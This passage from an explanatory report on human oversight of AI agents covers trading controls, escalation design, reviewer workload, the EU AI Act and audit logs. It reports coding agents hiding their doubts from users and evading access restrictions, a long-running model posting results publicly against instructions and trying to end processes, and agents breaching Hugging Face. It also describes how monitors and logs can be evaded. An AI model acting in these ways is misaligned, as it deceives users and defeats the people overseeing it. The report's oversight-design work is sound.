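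These soft blocks also had no upper limit, so the same click that released a basket slightly over $100 million could release one almost 2,000 times as large. A better system would let the trader override warnings within a certain range, require a second person to approve orders above it, and forbid the largest orders. It would also show the basket's total value first and ask the trader to override each kind of warning separately. Citigroup made some of these changes within two weeks, adding a $4 billion hard block for baskets and cutting the limit for a single stock to $250 million.

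An earlier rule change made the 2022 error worse. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error. A temporary change to a rule needs an end date, just as permission to release a single order does.

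### Should stopping be easier than releasing?

Many designers would let almost anyone stop an action but require more authority to release one. They argue that a wrongful stop usually causes a delay, while a wrongful release may cause irreversible damage. Suppose holding up an honest $250 refund costs a shop $5 in staff time and goodwill, while paying a false claim costs it $250. Even a weak suspicion then justifies holding a refund, because doing so is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is more than about 2%.

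The Citigroup trader, by contrast, released the orders with two clicks but needed several attempts to cancel them. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected and growing exposure, went back to the order system and found the mistake, but the orders kept trading until 9:10:30.

Someone also has to notice the problem, or even an easy stop button won't help. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the trader released the orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them, while answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that, at a second monitoring team, software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

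The case for easy stopping is weaker when the parts of an action depend on each other. The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice describes an example from May 2018, when a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares to Citigroup. Citigroup had to buy and sell that number of shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were larger than it allowed. Citigroup's staff saw that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two, and sent an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They did not see that the sale had also been rejected until the auction was over. The purchase pushed the price up because there was no sale to balance it. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

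The exchange's limit was reasonable, and if both orders had stayed blocked, the client would probably have faced only a delay. The loss came from releasing part of a transaction while the rest remained stopped. Citigroup's monitoring tool didn't link the two orders, so the staff had no warning that they belonged together. A similar problem can arise if someone halts an AI agent after it charges a customer but before it records the payment, because whoever finishes the job may charge the customer again.

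*Harnessing Embodied Agents* notes that many robot tasks cannot pause safely unless the system preserves their state. For example, a robot that cuts its power while carrying a glass may drop it. The paper's framework therefore treats pausing, stopping, rolling back to a safe state and handing control to a person as separate interventions. If someone walks up to the robot, it pauses and waits for a person to supervise. If its grip is slipping, it may need to put the glass down before pausing.

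The argument for easy stopping holds if the designers have worked out in advance what state the system will be in after it stops. One button should be enough to trigger a stop, but the software may first have to finish a payment, cancel both halves of a trade or put down a glass. For a system that keeps a patient breathing, the safe response to a fault may be to continue under manual control. Restarting should require more authority than stopping because it is a form of release, and the person restarting the system should know why someone stopped it.

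### What overrides reveal about the check

When people keep overriding a check, either the check is poor or the people are careless. US banking regulators addressed overrides in their 2011 guidance on models, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In the version from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, FDIC (2024), an override is treated as a sign that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended. The guidance is that banks should document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track their outcomes. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model often needs revision, according to the guidance.

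The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the banking agencies rescinded all three of their versions together. The new guidance keeps the general duty to monitor models and welcomes feedback from their users, but has no counterpart to the passage on overrides. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, and says that regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. The old passage remains good advice, although it never applied to agents specifically.

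Its weak point is that it infers a bad model from a high override rate. In a hypothetical example, three hospitals use prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. At each hospital, the software issues 1,000 warnings and the doctors override 900, a rate of 90%.

| | Hospital A: poor check, careful doctors | Hospital B: better check, careless doctors | Hospital C: poor check, careless doctors |
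|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about a real danger | 60 | 500 | 60 |
| Real dangers overridden | 5 | 450 | 54 |
| False warnings overridden | 895 | 450 | 846 |
| Overrides that were justified | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| Real dangers acted on | 92% | 10% | 10% |

Hospital A should fix its software. Hospital B should find out why its doctors ignore good warnings, and loosening the check would make matters worse. Hospital C has to do both, and its two problems may be connected, since doctors who see mostly false warnings may stop reading them.

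The share of justified overrides cannot reliably distinguish Hospital A from Hospital C. Doctors in Hospital C dismiss nine warnings in ten regardless of the danger, yet 94% of their overrides are justified because almost all the warnings are false. A manager who looked only at the overrides might conclude that the doctors had good judgement.

In Hospital A, 55 of the 100 warnings that doctors followed concerned a real danger, compared with 5 of the 900 they overrode, so the doctors were clearly telling real dangers from false alarms. In Hospital B, the share is 50% in both groups, and in Hospital C it is 6% in both, as would happen if doctors clicked without reading. A hospital could estimate these shares by having pharmacists judge a random sample from each group without knowing what the doctor decided.

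Data that is easier to collect can narrow the search. GitHub shows organizations which types of secret and which projects have the most bypasses, and how often people give each reason. If developers across many projects bypass the block for one type of secret, its detection rule may be faulty. If developers on one project bypass blocks for every type, the manager should talk to that team. GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests are included in the secret scanning* (2024) adds the number of requests by status and the average time that reviewers take. But the people who override the block supply the reasons, so someone still has to verify a sample.

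Overrides also provide evidence that a company could not otherwise get. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, but if a loan officer overrides the refusal, it eventually finds out. These results are biased because officers choose the applicants they trust, but a bank that discards them loses one of its few ways to measure the check's false positives.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

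Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these design choices into law for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
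- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement fits the robot and trading examples, because a stop that leaves the system in a dangerous state would not satisfy it. The Act does not generally require a second person to agree. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd with cameras, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border control where the rule would be disproportionate. Article 26 requires the organization using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,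 authority and support.

The Act leaves open how closely people must watch an agent. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, argues that effective oversight requires a decision and a recorded reason for every consequential action, because a series of individually harmless actions can leak data. The post also promotes an open-source tool for recording these. Remy Wehrung replied that companies should first have to justify letting one agent read, export and delete data, and warned against requiring permission for everything. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that only a small share of actions would go to a person.

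Their exchange is opinion, not law, and Article 14 does not mention individual actions. A record of every action would be useful evidence of oversight, but it would not satisfy the article if the person responsible could not stop the agent. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the shop's refund agent would probably not be one.

Companies have longer to comply with the Act's high-risk duties than older descriptions suggest, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that rank job applicants, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from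 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

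## When should a decision go to a person, and to whom?

A supervisor can stop a bad refund only if it reaches her in time. Whoever designs an escalation path has to choose five settings. For the shop's refund agent, they might be:

- **Trigger:** the refund is over $100.
- **Recipient:** the supervisor on shift, or the finance team if she is away.
- **What the recipient sees:** the order, the photographs, the customer's earlier refunds and the exact payment the agent proposes.
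- **Time limit:** four hours.
- **Default, if nobody answers:** the refund stays on hold and the customer gets a message about the delay.

The settings depend on each other. If the supervisor works only in the mornings and the finance team doesn't watch the queue, most afternoon refunds will get the default decision.

### What should trigger an escalation?

A fixed threshold, such as $100, takes little computation and is easy to predict. But it ignores context, so a $90 refund goes through without review even if the customer has already claimed five refunds this month. An agent can also stay under the limit by splitting a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the threshold applies to the risk of the agent's whole plan and depends on the person the agent is working for. This kind of threshold would catch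 a split payment if the plan lists all the parts.

Irreversibility is a better guide to how much a mistake matters. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* gives the examples of permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Taken literally, this would require a person to review every email before it is sent.

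Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by impact as well as reversibility, which avoids this problem. Their gate first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then allows whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore reaches a person, whereas a system with only a list of triggers would let it through. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

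An agent can refer a case to a person when it is uncertain, which helps with cases that fit no rule, such as a photograph it can't interpret. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists confidence below a threshold among the common triggers for referral. This fails when the agent is confident but wrong, or if it hides its doubts. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, reports that some of OpenAI's internal coding agents expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their answers to users. Less often, agents asked for unnecessary confirmation, sometimes to avoid a difficult step. A company should therefore not rely on the agent alone to decide when to ask.

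A single block is often a false positive, so repeated blocks are a better reason to involve a person. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorized access and for multiple failed attempts to use a tool. A count doesn't show whether a tool is broken or an agent is trying to get past a limit, so the person alerted needs to see the attempts. Counting also misses an agent that gets past the limit on its second try.

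The hardest trigger to build is one for a suspicious sequence of steps that are each acceptable on their own. It has to assess where the steps are leading, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that does this using the whole session. A simpler trigger detects unusual behaviour, such as IMDA's example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. But a road closure could explain the route, and the person who receives the alert may have to read hours of history to find out.

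### Who should receive it, and what should they see?

The recipient needs the authority to make the decision, the knowledge to judge it and the time to review the case. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* allows the recipient to be a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. Passing a case to another agent helps only if that agent has facts or permissions the first one lacked. IMDA points out that people who use agents to write code may also lack the expertise to review it. The shop's supervisor can judge a photograph of broken headphones, but probably not a command that changes the customer database.

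IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, leave out long logs, and include useful details such as the risk or a confidence score. This advice is in some tension with an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen gave them more facts. A request can be both short and informative if it states the consequence of the action first and lets the reviewer open the evidence.

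Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it describes a command that makes a compressed copy of a database as "a read-only operation". The command only reads the original database, but it also creates a complete second copy, which matters if the database holds customers' records. The explanation mentions the copy, but a hurried reader may stop at "read-only".

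The recipient may also need more options than approving or rejecting a request. IMDA suggests a yes or no for routine requests, the option to edit a complex plan before the agent starts, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. Writing a justification takes time, so a company can realistically require one for only a small share of requests.

### Proceed, notify or hold

Many designs sort actions into tiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes three: the agent proceeds, it notifies a person who has a short time to cancel (for example, 30 seconds), or it waits for approval.

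The notification tier saves time, but silence counts as consent. Thirty seconds is enough time to object for someone who is watching the agent work, but if the person is in a meeting, the action goes ahead as it would have without the notification. This tier therefore suits actions that someone can undo later, such as changing a draft or moving a meeting.

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, uses tiers for its own IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

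| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes and the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent diagnoses and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | People do the work; the agent does not touch it |

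Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible, which seems too generous. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't recall files that someone copied in the meantime. The user's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the person confirming the access is the one who asked for it. The case study gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often this happens.

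Tiers can also depend on the kind of power the agent or user wants to exercise. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that handle money, lets an action proceed if it passes every policy check and requires a person to confirm it if it fails one. A critical change to the policy itself requires biometric authentication (such as a fingerprint) on the device, so it is harder to make than an exception to the policy.

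An approval can last longer than the action that prompted it. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. This seems backwards, since shell commands can do more damage than edits. Tencent partly compensates with a monitor that prompts the user again if a later command of an approved type looks suspicious.

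### What should happen if nobody answers?

The time limit for a person to answer should depend on how soon delay becomes harmful. Suppose an agent monitoring a pharmacy's fridges proposes moving vaccines out of one that has failed. If the vaccines spoil after 60 minutes and moving them takes 20, the person has at most 40 minutes to answer.

IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails (for example, because supervisors are unreachable) or when an agent attempts something no approval policy covers. This is right for most payments, deletions and transfers of data to outsiders, because they are hard to undo and can usually wait.

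Doing nothing is wrong for the vaccines, because it ruins them. The pharmacy could let the agent move them to the backup fridge if nobody answers within 30 minutes, provided that fridge is working. A person can move them back later.

When nobody answers a request for approval, a temporary measure can often leave a person free to approve or refuse it later. Suppose a bank's agent suspects that thieves are emptying an account and asks to block it permanently. If nobody answers, the bank could freeze the account for a few hours, after which a person can still release it or block it permanently. A freeze can also do harm, for example if the customer needs to buy medicine, so the bank should set an end time for the freeze and have someone on call.

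If the system approves requests that no one answers, an attacker can get harmful actions through by flooding the queue or asking at 3 a.m. If it refuses them, an attacker can stop legitimate work by flooding the queue. A company should therefore limit how many requests one agent can have open at once.

#### While the request waits

The agent doesn't have to stop working while it waits for a person's decision. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), it receives an estimated waiting time and can do other tasks or tell the user about the delay. It can also plan an alternative, but if it gives a customer store credit while a refund is pending, and a supervisor then approves the refund, the customer receives both.

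That design stores the exact request and resumes from the same point after approval, so the agent can't change the amount in the meantime. But the facts can still change. For example, the customer's bank may have already returned the money. *Faramesh* treats a person's approval as a new fact and checks the action again before releasing it, so it can stop the refund if the bank's payment is on record. A good system would keep the request fixed and also check it again before release.

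A company also needs a rule for requests that are still open when someone stops the agent. In *AESP*, freezing an agent immediately rejects all its pending requests, so a supervisor can't approve a request from an agent that a colleague has just frozen. The freeze also blocks new actions and remains in place after a restart.

### How many decisions can people review?

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each proposes 50 consequential actions a day, or 10,000 in total. If 2% of those actions escalate, people have 200 requests to review each day. At five minutes each, the reviews take almost 17 hours.

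If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on escalated requests, three reviewers can handle up to 216 a day, which is just enough. If the escalation rate doubles, they fall far behind.

| | 2% escalate | 4% escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 400 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 16 hours 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Reviewers needed | 3 | 6 |
| Requests left over with three reviewers | 0 | 184 |

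At 4%, 46% of the cases that the company thought important enough for a person are decided by default. The company either refuses or carries out 184 actions a day that nobody has read, depending on whether it treats silence as a no or a yes. If requests stay on hold instead, the backlog passes 900 after five working days. The reviewers could try to get through all 400 daily requests, but would have only 2.7 minutes for each, and the quality of their decisions would probably fall.

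The load can double without anyone changing a rule if the company adds another 200 agents, or if faster agents each propose 100 actions a day.

Daily totals also hide busy periods. Suppose half of the 200 requests at the 2% rate arrive evenly over the first two hours. Three reviewers can handle 72 in that time, which leaves 28 in the queue, and the last request waits about 47 minutes. With a 30-minute limit, some requests would expire even though the reviewers had enough time over the whole day.

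Before the company raises the threshold to shorten the queue, it should sample the actions that the new threshold would let through. Otherwise, the number of staff determines how much risk it accepts. The company can also reduce the number of actions that need a person's approval. According to IMDA, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let users of its coding agents choose sandboxes in which the agents can run some commands without asking.

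Another method is to make one decision cover many actions. The data company Terminal 3 uses an agent for its monthly payroll. IMDA describes how the human resources director sets limits before each run, including which records the agent can use and the maximum total bank transfer. The system blocks anything outside those limits. This replaces a long series of approvals with one that the director has time to consider, but it doesn't catch a wrong payment within the limits.

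Some work will always need a lot of review. If the invented company sent 30% of its actions to a person, as Dayos does with the middle group of its requests, the reviews would take 250 hours a day. At that rate, the company would do better to give its agents less to do.

### How OpenAI handles alerts about its own agents

OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to decide which sessions of its internal coding agents people should investigate. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model reads the whole session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes. Suspicious cases go to OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team.

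Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. That is roughly seven a day, and fewer than one session in 10,000, so people have time to investigate each one.

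A small number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses little. It flagged every case that employees had reported and found others. But employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, is not monitored.

One alert concerned an agent that kept trying to evade an access restriction before it settled on a permitted solution. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged these attempts. It rewrote the instructions, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them. An alert like this has to reach someone who can change the instructions, because stopping one session would leave the cause in place.

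#### A pause for a long-running model

A monitor that reviews a session only after it ends is of little use if the session lasts for days. OpenAI describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which it gave to a limited number of staff. The model took unwanted actions that pre-release tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also posted them to a public project on GitHub. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

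OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added the monitor that follows the whole session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

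The user is a reasonable person to ask because they know what the task was meant to achieve. But they want the task finished and may not know the company's security rules, so an alert about sending material outside the company should probably go to a security team as well.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July 2026 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use. OpenAI gives no counts, and one of the misses it rated low in severity was an attempt to end every process the model was allowed to end on a machine, which failed only because the command timed out. A severity level based on the damage done would rank this attempt too low, because the same command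 could succeed next time.

By August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI had a stricter rule for the most serious alerts. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a suspected violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a false alarm within half an hour, they should pause the activity.

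The teams therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong with an activity before they stop it. This is a good default for training and testing, where a pause mostly causes delay. But OpenAI's target for producing the alert is another 30 minutes, so an activity could run for an hour before anyone has to pause it. Someone also has to carry out the pause, and each of the three teams paged may assume that another will do it.

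OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

### What official guidance requires

Singapore has published some of the most specific official advice on when an agent must ask a person. The government launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, as announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A version from May 2026 takes in feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance, not law. IMDA recommends that companies define checkpoints for human approval, which can include:

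- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in medicine or law, and anything that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions;
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent entering a database outside its work;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases.

IMDA also distinguishes between alerts by priority. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may require stopping the agent until someone has looked at it. The framework leaves the thresholds and time limits to each company, which is reasonable because the right limits for a pharmacy fridge are very different from those for a refund.

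Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers what people must be able to do with a high-risk system, such as override its output or stop it. Apart from the rule on biometric matches, it doesn't list occasions when the system must wait for approval, such as before making a payment. A company could satisfy Singapore's advice with an approval button and still lack the stop procedure that the Act requires. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models in banking excludes AI agents.

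A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, as IMDA advises. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewers are inattentive or that the agent's actions are sound, so the company should also add a few requests it knows are harmful and see whether the reviewers reject them.

The GDPR's right to human intervention lets the person affected by a decision ask for a human to step in, a trigger that none of the technical designs include. IMDA also advises companies to give users a human contact for complaints about an agent's decision. These requests and complaints can catch mistakes that every other trigger missed, because a customer wrongly refused a refund knows that the headphones arrived broken. But they help only people who know that a decision was made and have time to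 challenge it.

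## How should the record show whether a rule or a person acted?

A customer who disputes a refusal, or a manager who discovers a bad payment, needs to know who or what made the decision. The simplest record has one field for this, with the values "automated" and "human". The shop's $250 refund shows why that is not enough, because the money could go out in four ways:

- A person approves it. The supervisor opens the order, looks at the photographs and agrees.
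- A standing exception releases it. Last week a manager learned that a batch of headphones was faulty, and wrote an exception that lets the gate pay refunds of up to $300 on that batch without asking anyone.
- A model approves it, because the shop has given a second model the authority to approve refunds of up to $500.
- A timeout releases it. The gate asks the supervisor, who is off sick, and the shop has set its queue to pay after four hours without an answer.

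The supervisor's approval is clearly "human" and the model's is "automated". The standing exception could be either, because a person decided that such refunds should go out but never saw this one. The timeout could also be either, because the request went to a person's queue but nobody answered it. If each of these four routes accounted for a quarter of the shop's large refunds, the share labelled "human" could be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on how the engineers classified the exception and the timeout.

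The single field combines what made the decision with what gave it the right to do so. The shop should store these two facts separately.

| | Person | Standing exception | Model | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of decider | Person | Rule | Model | Timeout |
| Decider | The supervisor's account | Exception 14 | Approval model, version 3 | Queue setting, version 2 |
| Source of authority | Supervisor's role, up to $500 | Written by the manager on 2 June, ends 30 June | Granted by the head of finance, up to $500 | Default set by the head of support |
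| Did a person consider this refund? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What to examine if the refund was wrong | The supervisor's screen, workload or judgement | The exception | The model or its limit | The default or the staffing |

### A decision record, field by field

Here is a full decision record for the refund that the supervisor approved.

| Field | Entry | What the shop could not tell without it |
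|---|---|---|
| Proposer and action | Refund agent, version 12, proposes $250 on order 1182 | Whether the shop paid what the agent had proposed |
| Check and version | Refund limit check, version 7 | Which limit applied that day |
| Finding | Over the limit | Whether the check worked |
| Decider and type | The supervisor's account; person | Whether anybody considered the refund |
| Source of authority | Supervisor's role, up to $500 | Whether she was allowed to approve it |
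| Override and reason | None | Whether she followed the process or set aside its result |
| Executor and result | The gate sent the call; the payment service paid $250 | Whether the money went out, and how often |
| Times | Proposed 14:02, checked 14:02, opened 14:31, approved 14:33, paid 14:33 | Whether she had time to look |

The record should include the version of the check because rules change. If the shop raises the limit to $300 in July, an auditor who tests a June refund against the current rule will wrongly conclude that the refund never needed approval. The check's finding needs its own field because the outcome can differ from it. A record that contains only "paid" looks the same whether the check passed the refund or somebody overrode a block.

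The override field should contain "none" if there was no override, because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to store one. When someone overrides an outcome, the record should include the outcome they replaced and their reason in their own words.

The times are useful but easy to overinterpret. If the supervisor approved the refund one second after opening it, she can't have studied the photographs. If she took two minutes, she may have studied them, or she may have been on the telephone. Also storing what her screen displayed would help the shop distinguish a careless approval from one based on a false summary.

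The gate and the payment service should write these entries, not the agent. An agent that misread "a manager has already approved this" as an approval would probably also record an approval. The gate should store the decision before it releases the payment, so that a crash cannot leave a payment without a recorded decision. It should also add a new entry for each event under a shared reference number and leave earlier entries unchanged. If the bank later returns the $250, the shop has entries for both the payment and its reversal.

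*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and the influence of any information it looked up. This could help an engineer find out why the agent proposed a refund for headphones that were not broken. The logged reasoning is weaker evidence of who decided, because an agent's account of its reasoning may be wrong.

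### What makes a record good enough to audit?

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict on something an agent did. They divide this into five dimensions:

- Action recoverability is whether the auditor can establish what happened. A log may include every refund but leave out the amounts. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions in the log separately from the share of necessary details stored for each. If the log lists all 1,000 refunds but holds only two of the five necessary details for each, it scores 100% on the one measure and 40% on the other.
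- Lifecycle coverage is whether the log includes the events around the action, such as refusals, retries, approvals and handovers. Suppose the supervisor refuses $250 and the agent then pays $100, $100 and $50. If the refusal is missing, the auditor finds three ordinary refunds.
- Policy checkability is whether the auditor can determine mechanically from the log that the action followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution is whether the auditor can trace the action back through everyone and everything involved, from the payment service to the agent to the person who gave it the task.
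- Evidence integrity is whether the auditor can rely on nobody having altered the log.

The paper argues that an audit needs all five dimensions, but it does not formally prove that the list is complete. It treats privacy as a limit on how to collect the evidence, not as a sixth dimension.

#### One missing field

Their Proposition 1 deals with gaps in the log. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to decide whether an action followed the rule, and L the log. If any field in F is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, then π(L) = ⊥. The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable", so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule.

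For example, the shop may require a person to approve every refund over $100. If its log contains only "approved: yes", the auditor cannot tell whether a person, a model or a timeout approved the $250 refund. More entries in the same format would not help. If four of the shop's ten rules depend on who or what made the decision, the auditor can check only the other six.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from how they define a required field. The result is also slightly too strict. An $80 refund complies with the shop's rule whoever approved it, so in that case the auditor doesn't need to know whether a rule or a person decided. It is still sound practical advice for a company to write down its rules, then list the facts that each one depends on, and only then design its log.

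A log format from Roitman, meant for agents that delegate tasks to each other, records the calling agent, the agent that did the work, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. A reference to the calling task lets an auditor follow the chain of delegation. But the format has no field for an approver, and its only outcomes are "completed", "failed" and "rejected". A company that used it alone could show which agent asked for the refund but not whether anybody had agreed to it.

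#### Four levels of protection against tampering

After a bad payment, someone at the shop might want to change "timeout" to "person", or the other way round. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how hard such a change would be to hide:

- At level 0, nothing protects the log, and anyone with access can alter an entry without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, the log is append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder the entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
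- At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.
- At level 3, the system also signs entries, or batches of them, with a secret key. An outsider can verify the signatures without having to trust the shop's own system.

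An administrator who can rewrite the whole file can get around a chain of hashes by editing entry 40 and then recalculating every later hash. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control, such as its accountant. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the entry is true.

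Companies also cannot add this protection afterwards. Nian and colleagues point out that signing last year's log today proves nothing about what happened to the log before today.

#### How much delay does this add?

Nian and colleagues use a test of Aegis, a program that several of them helped build, to answer the objection that all this would slow agents down. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, looks for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It stores the result in signed entries linked by hashes, which is level 3.

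Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 consecutive interceptions. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 chosen attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The 8.3 milliseconds cover extracting the content of the call, sending it to Aegis, classifying it and applying the rules. The paper does not list signing among these steps, although the abstract presents 8.3 milliseconds as the time the whole arrangement takes. Hashing, at least, takes almost no time. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks tool calls inside the operating system, adding an entry to the hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds, less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

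This is good evidence that the machinery is fast enough, but it comes from the people who built it, and nobody has yet used the framework for a complete audit of a working system. Speed was probably never the main obstacle. Aegis records which component made the call and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. An auditor needs that chain when one agent acts on instructions from another.

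Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover if the log is missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can work out which agent wrote which part. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When they removed everything that identified the agents, accuracy was between 21.5% and 24.5%. Even a perfect result would show only who wrote each passage, so it could not establish who approved a payment.

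### Records in trading, driving and content moderation

Three areas of law already require companies to record whether a person or a machine acted. Each divides the question differently and leaves out something that an agent's record needs.

#### Trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) specifies the contents of the trade reports that EU investment firms send to regulators. Its rationale is that regulators need to know whether a person or an algorithm made an investment decision, because either may be responsible for market abuse.

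The report has two fields for this. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, which is the choice to buy or sell a particular share or other instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, such as choosing the exchange. If a fund manager decides to buy a share and leaves an algorithm to choose where and how, the manager's identifier goes in field 57 and the algorithm's in field 59. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, makes the same distinction between algorithms that decide and algorithms that execute.

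The record has to identify the specific algorithm. The firm must give each algorithm an identifier unique to that set of code or trading strategy, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another. Regulators can then collect every trade that one algorithm made. An agent's record likewise needs to identify the model version, because "approved by a model" is of little use if the firm has run several versions.

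The regulation is weaker on shared decisions. If several people make an investment decision, or people and algorithms both take part in the execution, the firm reports only the person or algorithm with primary responsibility and leaves out the rest. It must choose according to criteria it set in advance, which makes it harder to pick whoever is convenient to blame afterwards. If an algorithm suggests a trade and a trader approves it with a click, the firm's criteria determine which of the two it reports.

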